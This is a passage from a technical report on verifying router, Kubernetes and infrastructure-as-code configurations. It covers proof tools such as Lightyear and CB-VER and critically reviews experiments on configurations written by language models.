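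Size also limits what a person can check. Pensieve's pruned tree has 200 leaves and so 199 comparisons, but the diagram that Meng and colleagues published shows only the top four layers, which can hold at most 15. Those layers were enough for them to notice that the last bitrate dominates the decision, and giving that input a more direct path through the neural network improved the network's score by 5.1%. Checking the tree would mean reading the remaining comparisons too, since any of them could contain a bad threshold. The full tree for the Heartbleed classifier had 899 nodes, and Jacobs and colleagues considered it largely impossible to understand.

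Generated programs are shorter, but there are more of them. A single search can produce dozens of candidates, and an operator who repeats the search whenever the workload changes will have new code to review each time. The specifications stay the same. The steel mill's 11 specifications fit on one page and apply to all 174 programs, so a reviewer with an extra hour would probably do more good by checking whether a specification is missing than by reading another program.

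## Proofs about the configuration itself

An operator can also check each configuration before applying it, without examining how the controller produced it. For networks, the main tool is a control-plane verifier. It reads the configuration files of all the routers, computes the routes they would select, and checks whether those routes satisfy a specification.

### From router files to a verdict

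The verifier first parses the files to extract the routers, the sessions over which they exchange routes, and the filters on each session. Import filters apply to routes received from a neighbour, and export filters to routes sent to one. Either can reject a route or change its attributes. Batfish, a widely used analysis tool, can read several vendors' formats, and other verifiers often rely on it for this step.

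Next, the verifier builds a model of route exchange. Zhang, Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues (2026), in *CB-VER*, describe a standard model that deals with one destination at a time. Each router v has an initial route, init(v), which is "no route" unless v is the destination or learns a route from outside the network. For each link, a function f gives the combined effect of the filters at its two ends. An operation ⊕ picks the better of two routes by the protocol's rules. The network is stable when every router already has the best route on offer:

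r(v) = init(v) ⊕ f₁(r(u₁)) ⊕ f₂(r(u₂)) ⊕ …,

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the neighbours of v, and f₁, f₂ and so on belong to the links from them.

The verifier then looks for routes that satisfy this equation at every router and checks r(v) in them. Reachability requires r(v) to be an actual route, and isolation requires it to be "no route".

Zhang and colleagues use an example with four routers. Router E can reach the destination, A, through either B or C, and the operator prefers B. E's configuration therefore gives routes from B a local preference of 300 instead of the default 100, and E chooses the route with the higher value. The query is whether E's route avoids C.

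### Simulation and constraint solving

Batfish answers such a query by simulation, passing routes between the modelled routers until nothing changes. A announces itself to B and C, they both offer E a route, and E picks the one with preference 300. That route avoids C, so the configuration passes. This result covers only the case where every link works and the neighbouring networks announce a known set of routes.

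Minesweeper treats the routes as unknowns. It gives the stability equations to an SMT solver, adds an on/off variable for each link, and searches for a solution in which E's route goes through C. If every link must be on, there is no solution. If one link may fail, the solver returns a counterexample in which the link between B and E is down. The preference for B therefore holds only while the path through B works, which is probably what the operator intended.

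Simulation becomes impractical when the operator wants a guarantee for many situations. A network with 50 links needs 50 more simulations to cover every single-link failure, but about 10¹⁵ to cover every combination of failures. Announcements from other networks are even harder to cover, because a neighbour can send almost any route with almost any attributes. A solver can cover all these failures and announcements in one query. If the network has more than one stable state, the solver also considers them all, whereas a simulation finds only the one it reaches.

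However, the solver has to reason about all the routers at once, which limits the size of network it can handle. *LIGHTYEAR* (Tang, Beckett and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which Minesweeper did not finish within two hours on a network of 40 routers with simple filters.

The stability equations also assume that the network settles. If its routes oscillate forever, the equations may have no solution. A search for a violation then finds nothing, which looks the same as a proof. An auditor can guard against this by first using the solver to check that a stable state exists.

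### The no-transit example

A network that buys connections from two Internet providers normally doesn't want to carry traffic between them. If it passed one provider's routes on to the other, the second provider could send traffic for those destinations through the network. In Tang and colleagues' example, router R1 connects to the provider ISP1, R2 connects to ISP2, and R3 connects to a customer. The no-transit specification is that R2 never sends ISP2 a route that came from ISP1.

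The configuration enforces this with a community, a 32-bit tag that routers can attach to a route. R1 attaches the tag 100:1 to every route from ISP1. R2 does not send ISP2 any route with that tag. No other filter removes the tag.

To state the specification precisely, a Lightyear user adds an imaginary attribute called FromISP1 to every route. R1's import filter for ISP1 sets it to true, the import filters for the other outside neighbours set it to false, and routes created inside the network start with it set to false. Nothing else changes it, and it doesn't affect how the routers behave.

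The user also writes an invariant for each location, which every route there must satisfy. Three are enough for the whole network.

| Location | Invariant |
|---|---|
| Sessions from outside neighbours into the network | None: a neighbour may send any route |
| Every router and internal session | A route from ISP1 carries the tag 100:1 |
| Session from R2 to ISP2 | No route comes from ISP1 |

Lightyear turns these into separate checks, each about a single filter, and gives each one to an SMT solver:

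1. Whatever route ISP1 sends, R1's import filter either rejects it or attaches the tag.
2. If a route from ISP1 enters an internal filter with the tag, it leaves with the tag or the filter rejects it.
3. If every route from ISP1 at R2 carries the tag, R2's export filter lets none of them through to ISP2.

These checks imply the specification by induction on the number of steps a route has taken. The first check guarantees that a route from ISP1 has the tag when it enters at R1. At each later step the route passes through one internal filter, and the second check guarantees that the tag survives. The route therefore still has the tag when it reaches R2, however many routers it has crossed, and the third check guarantees that it goes no further.

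Each router's check assumes that its neighbours obey their invariants. This reasoning isn't circular, because a router can only receive a route that its neighbour has already sent. Each step relies on earlier steps, back to when the route entered the network.

The proof does not depend on any particular link working. A failure can send a route along a different path, but the filters on that path have also passed their checks. The proof therefore covers every route that ISP1 could announce and every combination of failures, without examining any of those combinations.

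This is also why the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of sessions. Each direction of a session adds at most three checks, for the sender's export filter, the receiver's import filter and any routes the sender creates. The difficulty of each check depends on the complexity of a single filter. Minesweeper's worst-case running time, by contrast, grows exponentially with the size of the network. In the same test that stopped Minesweeper at 40 routers, Lightyear verified 100 routers in 5.5 minutes. Every router had a session with every other, so 100 routers meant about 10,000 sessions, counting each direction separately.

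Tang and colleagues point out that the condition on the internal filters is easy to miss. Suppose a language model rewrites R3's configuration and adds a line that clears all communities. The files on R1 and R2 are still correct, but a route that travels from R1 through R3 now reaches R2 without its tag, and R2 sends it to ISP2. Lightyear's check on R3's filter fails, and the solver returns a route that loses its tag there, which shows the engineer or the language model which filter to fix. After the repair, Lightyear only needs to recheck the filters that changed.

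An auditor doesn't have to trust the invariants. If one is wrong, either a check fails or the invariants don't imply the specification, so a mistake leads to a false alarm and never to a false proof. The auditor does have to scrutinize the specification, including the definition of FromISP1. In this example, R3's import filter sets FromISP1 to false for every route the customer sends. If the customer also bought service from ISP1 and passed on ISP1's routes, the proof would not cover them.

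A network that never sent ISP2 anything would satisfy no-transit, so the operator also needs a progress specification requiring that the customer's routes eventually reach ISP2. To check this, the operator gives Lightyear a path from the customer through R3 and R2 to ISP2 and describes the routes expected at each point on it. Lightyear checks that every filter on the path lets these routes through, along with any other route to the same destinations that R3 or R2 might prefer.

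A customer could attach the tag 100:1 to its own routes, and R2 would then refuse to send them to ISP2. To satisfy both specifications, R3 has to remove the tag from the customer's routes as they enter. The second guarantee is weaker than the first because it holds only if the customer announces its routes and the links on the chosen path are working.

### Lightyear in a cloud provider's network

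Tang and colleagues ran Lightyear for six months on the wide-area network of a major cloud provider, with hundreds of routers and tens of thousands of sessions. They checked that the network never accepts any of 11 kinds of bad route from its neighbours, such as routes to addresses that nobody should announce. The slowest of the 11 took 15 minutes to check across all devices, with the checks running one after another.

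They found 11 configuration errors. In one case, hundreds of sessions should have filtered routes the same way, but a handful did not. None of the errors had caused an immediate problem, but each could have caused one after a failure or a change in a neighbour's announcements, so testing under normal conditions would probably have missed them.

The provider also reuses some private addresses in different regions, and traffic to such an address has to stay in its region. Each region has its own tag for routes to these addresses. Lightyear found a router with a tag that was missing from the provider's list, and the operators confirmed that this could have misrouted traffic.

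Finding the right invariants took several rounds. When a check failed, the researchers asked the operators whether the configuration was wrong or the invariant had missed a special case. They also learned to verify several simple specifications separately, because a single combined specification was harder to write and usually slower to check.

### Preferences and failures: CB-VER

Lightyear cannot prove that E's route avoids C in the four-router example. No safety specification fits, because E may well use C briefly if B's announcement arrives late. The operator needs a guarantee that E eventually chooses B and keeps using it. CB-VER proves specifications of this kind, which hold from some point onwards as long as the configuration and surroundings stay the same.

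The user writes two sets of routes for each router v. I(v) contains every route that v might have at any time, and Q(v) contains the routes that it may have once the network has settled. For E, Q(E) contains only routes with preference 300 that go through two links and avoid C. CB-VER then tests each link from a router u to a neighbour v with the condition

if s ∈ Q(u) and t ∈ I(v), then t ⊕ f(s) ∈ Q(v).

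In words, if u has settled and sends its route s to v, then v ends up with a settled route, whatever route t it had before. The link from B to E passes because E prefers B's route to any other route it might have. The link from C to E fails because E will accept the route through C if it has no route yet.

CB-VER draws a graph of the links that pass and checks whether they connect every router to the destination. Here A connects to B and C, and B connects to E, so the proof succeeds. A's route reaches B and settles it, and B's route then settles E. The failed link doesn't affect the proof because E doesn't depend on it. Lightyear requires the user to supply the path for such an argument, whereas CB-VER finds the graph itself. Zhang and colleagues also checked that the method is sound using Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

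If the graph stays connected after the loss of any k of its links, the specification holds despite any k link failures. In the example, losing the link from B to E disconnects E, so CB-VER cannot prove that E avoids C after a failure. If the graph becomes disconnected, the proof no longer applies, but the real network might still satisfy the specification.

On artificial data-centre networks, CB-VER verified each of four specifications for 2,000 routers within 20 minutes, using 16 processors. A verifier modelled on Minesweeper, running on one processor, failed to verify one of those specifications for 180 routers within 24 hours. Even after allowing for the extra processors, the modular method is much faster. These networks are very regular, so each benchmark, including the real network described next, needed only 22 to 61 lines of specification. An irregular network would presumably need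 more.

That real network was Internet2, with 10 internal routers, 283 outside neighbours and over 100,000 lines of configuration. CB-VER took 22 seconds to check that certain tagged routes never leave the network, and found three counterexamples. An earlier tool, Timepiece, took 42 minutes on the same question and found none, because its specification left out some locations. An auditor comparing only the results could easily have blamed one of the tools. Zhang and colleagues add that the counterexamples may not be real bugs, since conditions outside the configuration files might rule them out.

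CB-VER can also fail to prove a specification that is true. The method is complete if every filter preserves the order of preference between routes and the protocol ranks all routes consistently, but operators' filters often don't meet these conditions.

### Kubernetes controllers and their settings

Kubernetes runs copies of programs in groups called pods, on a cluster of machines called nodes. Several controllers manage the pods. The scheduler places each pod on a node, the autoscaler changes the number of pods, and an optional descheduler evicts pods that are in the wrong place. Each controller has its own settings, and settings that are valid separately can conflict.

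*Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2023) describes a case with three nodes, two in one zone and one in another. The settings require the number of pods to differ by at most one between any two nodes, and by at most one between the two zones. Five pods fit, but a sixth never starts, although there is plenty of room for it. Putting two pods on each node would place four in one zone and two in the other, and putting three in each zone would place three on one node and only one on another.

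In another case, the scheduler treats such a rule as a preference, but the descheduler treats it as a requirement. The scheduler places a pod in violation of the rule, the descheduler evicts it, another controller creates a replacement, and the scheduler puts the replacement in the same place, so the cycle never ends. Checking each controller's settings separately would not reveal this cycle, which resembles the traffic that swung between the two office links.

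Kivi uses a model checker to explore every possible order of controller actions and outside events, such as node failures, maintenance and changes in load. Liu and colleagues modelled six controllers by hand, mostly from the Kubernetes source code.

Exploring a cluster with hundreds of nodes this way would take far too long. Kivi starts with the smallest possible cluster and adds nodes and pods until it finds a violation or reaches a limit. This assumes that settings that can fail will fail in a small cluster. In eight cases based on real failures, the largest cluster needed to reproduce the problem had 3 nodes and 6 pods. Liu and colleagues doubled the largest values they had found to set a limit of 6 nodes of each type and 6 pods per node.

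Kivi checked most cases within 100 seconds and all within 25 minutes. Without the small-cluster method, representative cases took more than 10,000 seconds at 50 nodes or fewer. Kivi found every known violation and raised no false alarms on corrected versions of the settings. It also found two new problems in the descheduler, one of which the Kubernetes maintainers confirmed.

If Kivi finds no failures, that is strong evidence but not a proof for larger clusters. The evaluation tested the size limit on the same eight cases used to set it, so it was unlikely to reveal a failure that needs a larger cluster. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some failures depend on proportions or absolute numbers. For example, losing one node is immediately obvious in a cluster of three but may go unnoticed in a cluster of fifty until more nodes fail.

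Anvil, a framework Sun and colleagues published in 2024, applies proof to the controller's code. The developer writes a Kubernetes controller and a machine-checkable proof that, if the declared state stops changing, the controller eventually brings the cluster to that state and keeps it there. This specification has the same form as CB-VER's. Sun and colleagues proved it for three controllers, which manage ZooKeeper, RabbitMQ and Fluent Bit.

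Kivi and Anvil cover different risks. Anvil's proof applies to every state an operator might declare, so it doesn't have to be repeated for each new file. But it doesn't show that the declared state is a good one. If a language model writes a deployment file that asks for one copy of a program instead of ten, a correct controller will run one copy.

### Specifications that nobody wrote down

A verifier can only check what someone has specified, and many operators have never written down how their network should behave. Config2Spec (Birkner et al., 2020) derives a specification from the existing configuration by listing the statements that the configuration satisfies, such as which routers can reach which destinations.

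This is circular if the aim is to find errors in that same configuration. Suppose R1 fails to tag ISP1's routes. The tool would list the resulting leak as normal behaviour. A verifier would then confirm that the faulty configuration meets its specification, and would reject the repair.

The derived list is much more useful for checking a new configuration against an old one. If a controller rewrites the configuration of a network that has run well for years, any statement that no longer holds reflects either an intended change or a mistake, and an engineer can decide which. An engineer can also review the list itself, although 100 routers and 100 destinations can produce 10,000 statements about reachability alone.

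Other sources of specifications do not depend on the configuration being right. Some rules apply to nearly every network, such as rejecting routes to addresses that nobody should announce. Documents the operator keeps for other purposes can also supply specifications, as the cloud provider's list of regional tags did. Comparing devices that should be alike can reveal one that behaves differently, without anyone specifying the correct behaviour.

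The cloud provider's specifications were not entirely independent of its configuration either. Tang and colleagues inspected the configuration files as well as interviewing the operators, and they sometimes changed the specification after a failed check. Each change may have been justified, but an auditor should ask for the reason, because weakening a specification is the easiest way to make a configuration pass.

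Even a correct specification may leave out a requirement. In *Explainable Network Verification via Localized Subspecification*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that must not announce private addresses in the block 10.0.0.0/16. A filter that blocks exactly that range passes verification, but so does one that blocks 10.0.0.0/8, which is 256 times as large and includes routes that the network needs. The second filter passes because nobody specified that those routes must get through.

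### Verifier models that differ from real routers

A proof about a configuration is only as reliable as the verifier's model of the routers. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) explains that such models are hard to get right because vendors depart from the published standards, their documentation is incomplete, and router behaviour changes between software releases. The paper cites a survey in which operators' most common reason for not using verifiers was that the tools did not support the features their networks run, as well as earlier work that found errors in prominent verifiers.

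One difference they describe concerns route reflectors, routers that pass routes on to others in the same network. Under the standard, a router choosing between two otherwise equal routes first compares the identities of the routers that introduced them, then the number of reflector groups each route has passed through. FRRouting, a widely used open-source router program, reverses this order, so a verifier that follows the standard can predict a different route from the one the router picks.

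Verifiers are also inconsistent with one another. Zhang and colleagues built SpecLens to explain verification results. It combines Batfish's simulation with Minesweeper's constraints, and they had to resolve several inconsistencies between the two before the combination worked.

One response is to run the actual router software in an emulator instead of using a model, and inspect the routes it produces. This covers every feature the software supports. But each run covers only one set of link failures and outside announcements, so the operator loses the guarantee about the others.

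Protogeros and colleagues propose keeping the model and using such runs to correct it. For each test configuration and set of conditions, a trusted reference supplies the actual routes. A solver then answers two questions about the model:

1. Can the model produce exactly these routes? If it can't, it excludes real behaviour, and the verifier could miss a violation.
2. Can the model produce any other routes? If it can, the verifier could raise false alarms.

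When either answer is wrong, a language model edits the verifier's code, and all the tests run again. A second language model reads the new code and invents tests that might break it.

Protogeros and colleagues tried this with two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, on a verifier of about 3,000 lines and three features the verifier did not support. In all six runs, the verifier ended up passing every test, and each run cost $19 to $42. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, failed on all three features. In five of the six runs, the invented tests exposed errors at least once after the verifier had passed all the original ones, so passing a fixed set of tests was poor evidence that the model was right.

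For two of the three features, the reference was Batfish rather than router software, so those runs show that the method can copy Batfish, including any mistakes in Batfish. Only the third feature, a way of running private networks over shared routers, was compared with emulated routers. The method doesn't prove that the model is correct, though Protogeros and colleagues fairly point out that hand-written verifiers don't come with such proofs either.

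An accurate model can still be too slow to use. For one feature, the verifier that Opus extended could not prove reachability for 18 routers under single-link failures within 20 minutes, while Sonnet's version took 0.16 seconds. After a general instruction to make the model scale, Opus reduced its version's time to 0.4 seconds. Protogeros and colleagues suggest that for a set of cases as small as all single-link failures, running each case separately may be faster than a symbolic proof.

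### Verdicts that operators cannot interpret

When verification fails, a tool such as Minesweeper returns a counterexample that involves the whole network, and the operator still has to find the faulty line. Lightyear and CB-VER avoid most of this work because each failed check concerns one filter or link. When verification succeeds, the operator learns even less, because the verdict doesn't indicate which lines the result depends on or which are safe to change.

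SpecLens addresses this by computing a subspecification, a condition that keeps the verified property true if everything else stays the same, for each line or value. For the filter on private addresses, the line must cover at least 10.0.0.0/16. An engineer who sees this condition next to a line that covers 10.0.0.0/8 can tell that the line blocks more than the rule requires.

To compute these conditions, SpecLens first simulates the network and records the route each router chooses. It then takes one router at a time, holds its neighbours' recorded routes fixed, and replaces one value in the configuration with an unknown. A solver finds which values would leave the router's choice unchanged. If every value would, SpecLens marks that part of the configuration as unconstrained.

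Most of a configuration does not matter for any given destination. Averaged over ten destinations, only 1.8% of almost 90,000 locations in Internet2 had a condition attached. The computation took about 10 minutes for Internet2 and 25 minutes for an artificial network of 1,280 routers.

Zhang and colleagues tested SpecLens with 15 network operators and 8 graduate students, who had to decide which proposed edits would preserve a specification. With subspecifications, accuracy was 52% higher and the tasks took 23% less time. The accuracy gains were statistically significant on only the two harder tasks of the four, and the time savings on only one. Operators gained less than students (39% compared with 164%), mainly because they made fewer mistakes to begin with. Sixteen of the 23 participants said they would use the tool, but its average usability score of 62 was below the usual benchmark of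 68.

Participants could also use AI assistants. One operator asked an assistant about a line in a filter. The assistant correctly explained what the line did but missed that another part of the network depended on it, and the operator then approved an unsafe change. The assistants sometimes gave wrong answers when they had only the configuration, and those answers became correct when participants also supplied the subspecifications.

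Subspecifications have two limits that matter for an audit. First, they apply to one change at a time. If two lines accept the same route, SpecLens marks each as free to change, but changing both can block the route. SpecLens warns about this and can compute a joint condition for several edits. Second, a subspecification can forbid a harmless change, because it requires each router to keep its present route even if another route would also satisfy the specification.

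A more serious problem is that the conditions protect only the routes the network uses now. Suppose a router reaches a destination through one neighbour and has a second neighbour as a backup. A line that affects only the backup route does not affect the current choice, so SpecLens could mark it as unconstrained. An operator could then delete it without breaking any condition, and the network would lose its backup. Before removing a line that SpecLens marks as unconstrained, an operator should check the edited configuration with a verifier that covers link failures.

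## Experiments on configuration written by language models

A verifier can prove that one configuration meets its specification. An operator deciding how closely to supervise a language model also needs to know how often its configurations fail, and that takes experiments. The results depend heavily on what the researchers count as success. They may require that a file parses (the software can read it), that it deploys (the routers or the cloud provider accept it and run it), that it does what the user asked, or that it breaks nothing that worked before. A file can meet one of these standards and fail another, and few experiments test all four.

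The models in these experiments range from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Each percentage describes only the model tested and may not hold for newer ones.

### Six routers and one prompt

Politis's October 2026 experiment, which produced the faulty Gemini configuration in the first section, compared the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.3), Gemini (Gemini 3 Flash) and Le Chat (Mistral Medium 3). Each chatbot had one attempt. Politis configured the six emulated routers by hand and compared their routing tables with those from each chatbot's commands. Every router should have learned six routes from its neighbours.

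ChatGPT's commands produced all six routes on every router. Gemini's produced only two routes on each of the four routers behind the border routers, and Le Chat's produced only one route per router. Le Chat's configuration lacked the commands that pass routes between OSPF and BGP, and it ran OSPF on the link meant for BGP alone. It also had the wrong identifying numbers for the two networks, a mistake that Politis chose not to count.

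The scoring formula has a gap. The Jaccard index, a standard way to compare two sets, divides the number of routes that both tables contain by the number that appear in either. Politis simplified it to

J = |Pₗ| / |Pᵣ|,

the number of routes in the chatbot's table divided by the number in the reference table. This assumes that a chatbot's commands never create an unwanted route. If a table had four correct routes and two unwanted ones, the true index would be 4/8, or 0.5, but the simplified formula would give 6/6, a perfect score. Such routes are a realistic possibility here. A border router that runs OSPF on the link between the networks, as Le Chat's did, would normally announce that link to the inner routers, whose reference tables don't include it.

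Politis also inspected ChatGPT's tables and found the same destinations as in the reference, so ChatGPT's perfect score doesn't depend on the shortcut. Politis calls its behaviour trustworthy, but one answer about one small network is weak evidence for that.

### Repairs that break something else

Protogeros and colleagues set a much harder task in their benchmark, Cornetto. They generated correct configurations for real network layouts with 20 to 754 routers, then injected between one and eight faults from a library of 27, such as a deleted filter or a wrong subnet mask. The resulting 231 scenarios averaged 16,000 lines of configuration each. The model received the layout, the faulty files and a list of the statements about traffic that were no longer true. It had to name the faulty routers, explain the faults and return its edits. Batfish then computed how the edited network would forward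 traffic.

Suppose a repair restores F of the broken statements, leaves U of them broken, and breaks R statements that held before. The benchmark computes

fix score = F / (F + U + R) and regression rate = R / (F + U + R).

If the faults broke 100 statements and the repair restores 60 but breaks 20 others, the fix score is 60/120, or 50%, and the regression rate is 17%. A repair counts as fully correct only if U and R are both zero.

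| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Fully correct repairs | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% | $0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% | $0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% | $0.18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% | $0.11 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% | $0.42 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.2% | 5.4% | 17.3% | $0.28 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% | $0.02 |

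Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Opus produced almost the same share of fully correct repairs, but Flash had three times the regression rate. That difference matters a great deal to operators who apply repairs directly, but those who test every repair before deployment can mostly ignore it and would probably choose Flash, which costs a tenth as much.

A low regression rate means little on its own, because a model can achieve one by making no changes. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, had the lowest regression rate of the nine models, at 2.0%. But its fix score was only 1.7%, so on average it broke slightly more than it restored.

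The regression test is demanding because the prompt omits most of what the model has to preserve. The correct networks satisfy 12,700 statements on average. The faults break about 1,500 of them, and the prompt lists only those. Protogeros and colleagues derived all the statements from the correct configuration, as Config2Spec does, so some probably describe incidental behavior that no operator cares about, such as traffic passing through a certain router only because that path is shortest. Some of the regressions may therefore be harmless. But the benchmark considers only the network with every link working, so a repair that removed a backup route would count as correct.

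Scores fell as networks grew. They also fell as the number of faults rose, because models often repaired one fault and overlooked the rest. Most models did better with the complete configuration than with only the faulty files, even though a person had already done part of the work by selecting those files. The other files evidently help a model infer how the routers depend on each other.

The benchmark also scores each model's explanation of the faults, using three language models as graders. Two of the graders, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus, were also among the models tested, which makes the explanation scores less reliable. The repair scores are unaffected because they come from Batfish.

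Each model had one attempt, plus one retry if a program could not read the model's edits. Protogeros and colleagues conclude that operators should put models in a loop with a verifier. This advice is sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

### Valid Terraform that fails security rules

Terraform is a language for declaring cloud resources such as storage, private networks and encryption keys. Its "validate" command checks the syntax and the references within a file. Its "plan" command shows what Terraform would create, without creating it.

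*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four small open models on 17 tasks for Amazon's cloud. Each model wrote 510 files, with six versions of each prompt and five runs of each version. Two security scanners, Trivy and Checkov, then examined the valid files. Trivy reports weaknesses by severity, and a file passed only if it had no finding of medium severity or above. Checkov checks a longer list of rules, such as those on encryption and logging, and a file passed only if it broke none of them.

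The first two results in the table are shares of all 510 files. The scanner results are shares of the valid files from the prompts with the most detailed security instructions.

| Model | Valid | Valid, and the plan succeeds | Passes Trivy | Passes Checkov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 62% | 16% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80% | 71% | 93% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 59% | 79% | 2% |
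| WizardCoder 33B | 78% | 64% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 49% | 40% | 7% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 wrote the most valid files but scored far below Claude Opus 4 and Gemini on Trivy. WizardCoder matched Gemini on validity and beat it on planning, yet almost none of its files passed either scanner. An operator would therefore learn almost nothing about the security of a model's files from how often they parse.

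The choice of denominator matters too. Vargas and colleagues rank another small model, CodeLlama 13B, first for planning because 94% of its valid files produced a plan. But only 132 of its 510 files were valid, so 24% of all its files produced a plan.

In 346 of the 413 failed plans, the file declared a variable but gave it no value, which an operator could supply in seconds. Adding an example of good Terraform to the prompt made this omission more common. GPT-5.4's successful plans fell from 185 to 133, apparently because the example also declared variables without values and the model copied its structure.

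The security results mostly measure whether a model follows a list of scanner rules. Without security instructions, the three large models together produced no file that passed Checkov and only 11 that passed Trivy. The most detailed prompts named the scanners' rules and the settings those rules require. Claude Opus 4 used this information well. GPT-5.4 did worse with the detailed list than with general advice, passing Trivy 24 times rather than 51, because it added encrypted logs with references that Trivy could not resolve.

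A file can fail Checkov without being dangerous. The two most frequent failures were storage without event notifications and storage without a copy in a second region, and many operators leave these features out deliberately.

None of these checks tests whether the file does what the user asked. If the user asked for a private network and the model declared a well-encrypted storage bucket instead, the file could still be valid, produce a plan and pass both scanners.

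### Ansible roles on running servers

In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) deployed Ansible code generated by 16 language models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ansible installs and configures software on servers, using packages of instructions called roles. Each model wrote one role per task.

First, the researchers asked for a role that installs the Tomcat web server, without mentioning security. Ten of the 16 roles had no syntax errors. None of the 16 used Ansible's encrypted store for passwords, and six set no file permissions.

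They then added security controls to the prompt, 21 for Tomcat and 7 for the database MongoDB, and specified the required values. The controls came from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes guides to secure settings. Only four models wrote roles that met the researchers' constraints and had no syntax errors. The researchers deployed these roles and scanned the running servers with the CIS's tool.

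| Model | Tomcat controls met | MongoDB controls met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Pixtral Large | 47.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 85.7% |

The abstract overstates Gemini 2.5 Pro's result by counting all four models as generating compliant code. Gemini's Tomcat role parsed and deployed, but it met only 8 of the 21 controls and so did not do most of what the prompt required.

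Konala and colleagues also report a fourfold improvement over human engineers, because the best of 119 published Tomcat roles met only 23.8% of the controls. This comparison is unfair to the engineers, who had written their roles for general use, while the models' prompt included the list that the scanner would later check, with the right answers. Without the list, only one of the 16 models scored above the average of all the Tomcat roles for security, and only one did for overall quality.

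According to the paper, the other 12 models failed mainly because they could not follow so many instructions at once. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, had the highest score of the 16 on a well-known test of repairing software. Because there was only one role per task, some of these failures may also have been due to chance.

The scan covers only security settings, so a role that restricted Tomcat so tightly that it couldn't serve web pages might still score well.

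### The generate, verify and repair loop

An engineer who gets a faulty file from a chatbot usually pastes the error message back and asks for a correction. A repair loop automates this:

1. The model writes a file from the user's request.
2. A program runs the checks, normally starting with the cheapest.
3. If a check fails, the program adds the error message to the prompt.
4. The model writes a new version, and the program runs all the checks again, since a repair can break something that passed before.
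5. The loop stops when every check passes or when it reaches a limit on attempts or time.

Suppose a user asks for an encrypted storage bucket in the company's usual region. The model's first file declares a variable for the region but gives it no value. The file is valid, so the program runs the plan, which stops with the message "No value for required variable", the most common planning error in the Terraform experiment. The program returns the message to the model, which sets the region to Virginia, and the plan succeeds. But the company's usual region is Frankfurt. The error message didn't include the right value, so the model guessed, and the remaining checks can't detect the mistake.

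In *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis*, Qi, Yu and Huang (2025) built a loop in which a language model writes router configuration and a program tests it. The program sets up the network in software containers, applies the model's files, and checks the interfaces, the sessions between neighbours and whether selected endpoints can reach each other. It then turns each failure into an instruction for the model. If two endpoints cannot communicate, for example, the instruction is to correct the addresses or add a rule that passes routes from one protocol to another. Gemini's configuration in Politis's experiment lacked such a rule, so a loop of this kind could well have repaired it.

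With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the loop found a passing configuration for 54.0% of 628 test networks within 5 attempts and for 88.2% within 20. The prompt included a working configuration from the most similar known network. Removing that example lowered the success rate within 20 attempts to 71.8%, and also using an unstructured prompt lowered it to 53.8%. A typical round took 6.5 seconds.

Qi and colleagues' figures for early successes are doubtful because they conflict. They report that 54.0% of the networks passed within five attempts, which would be 61% of all eventual successes, but they also report that only 36% of the successes came that early.

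*Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) divides the work on Terraform files among several language-model agents. Their loop checks syntax, security policy and cost, and tries to deploy each file in a test environment. On IaC-Eval, a benchmark of 458 tasks, GPT-5 scored 54.9 with retrieved examples alone and 74.0 with the loop. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 43.6 to 60.1. Without feedback from the trial deployment, GPT-5's score with the loop fell to 56.9, so most of the improvement seems to depend on that check.

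### When the same checks guide and judge

If the check is a sound proof that a configuration meets a complete specification, a configuration that passes on the twentieth attempt is as good as one that passes on the first. Most loops use weaker checks, such as a handful of reachability tests, so each additional attempt increases the chance that a faulty file passes.

Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts are correct, 2% are wrong in a way that the checks miss, and the checks reject the other 88%. With one attempt per request, an operator with 100 requests would deploy 10 correct files and 2 wrong ones. If the model instead retries until a file passes, with up to 20 independent attempts per request, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. The operator would then deploy about 77 correct files and 15 wrong ones. One deployed file in six is wrong in both cases, but retrying increases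 the number of wrong files because more requests end in a deployment.

This calculation assumes that all requests are equally difficult. A request that needed 18 attempts is probably one the model handles badly, so the file that finally passes deserves more suspicion. The feedback also steers the model towards whatever the checks measure, which may not be what the user wants.

GraphCue uses the same verifier to guide the model and to decide whether it has succeeded. The 88.2% is therefore the share of networks for which the loop satisfied that verifier. The share of correct configurations may be lower, and the experiment has no separate test to measure it.

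The Terraform experiment included one round of repair, and the scanners that supplied the feedback also judged the results. The share of GPT-5.4's files that passed Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%, and WizardCoder's rose from 0.5% to 42.1%. But WizardCoder still had no files that passed Checkov, although its feedback included Checkov's findings.

These percentages also leave out any file that was no longer valid after the repair. WizardCoder had 397 valid files before the repair round and 171 after it. The 72 or so that then passed Trivy are 42% of the 171 but 18% of the original 397.

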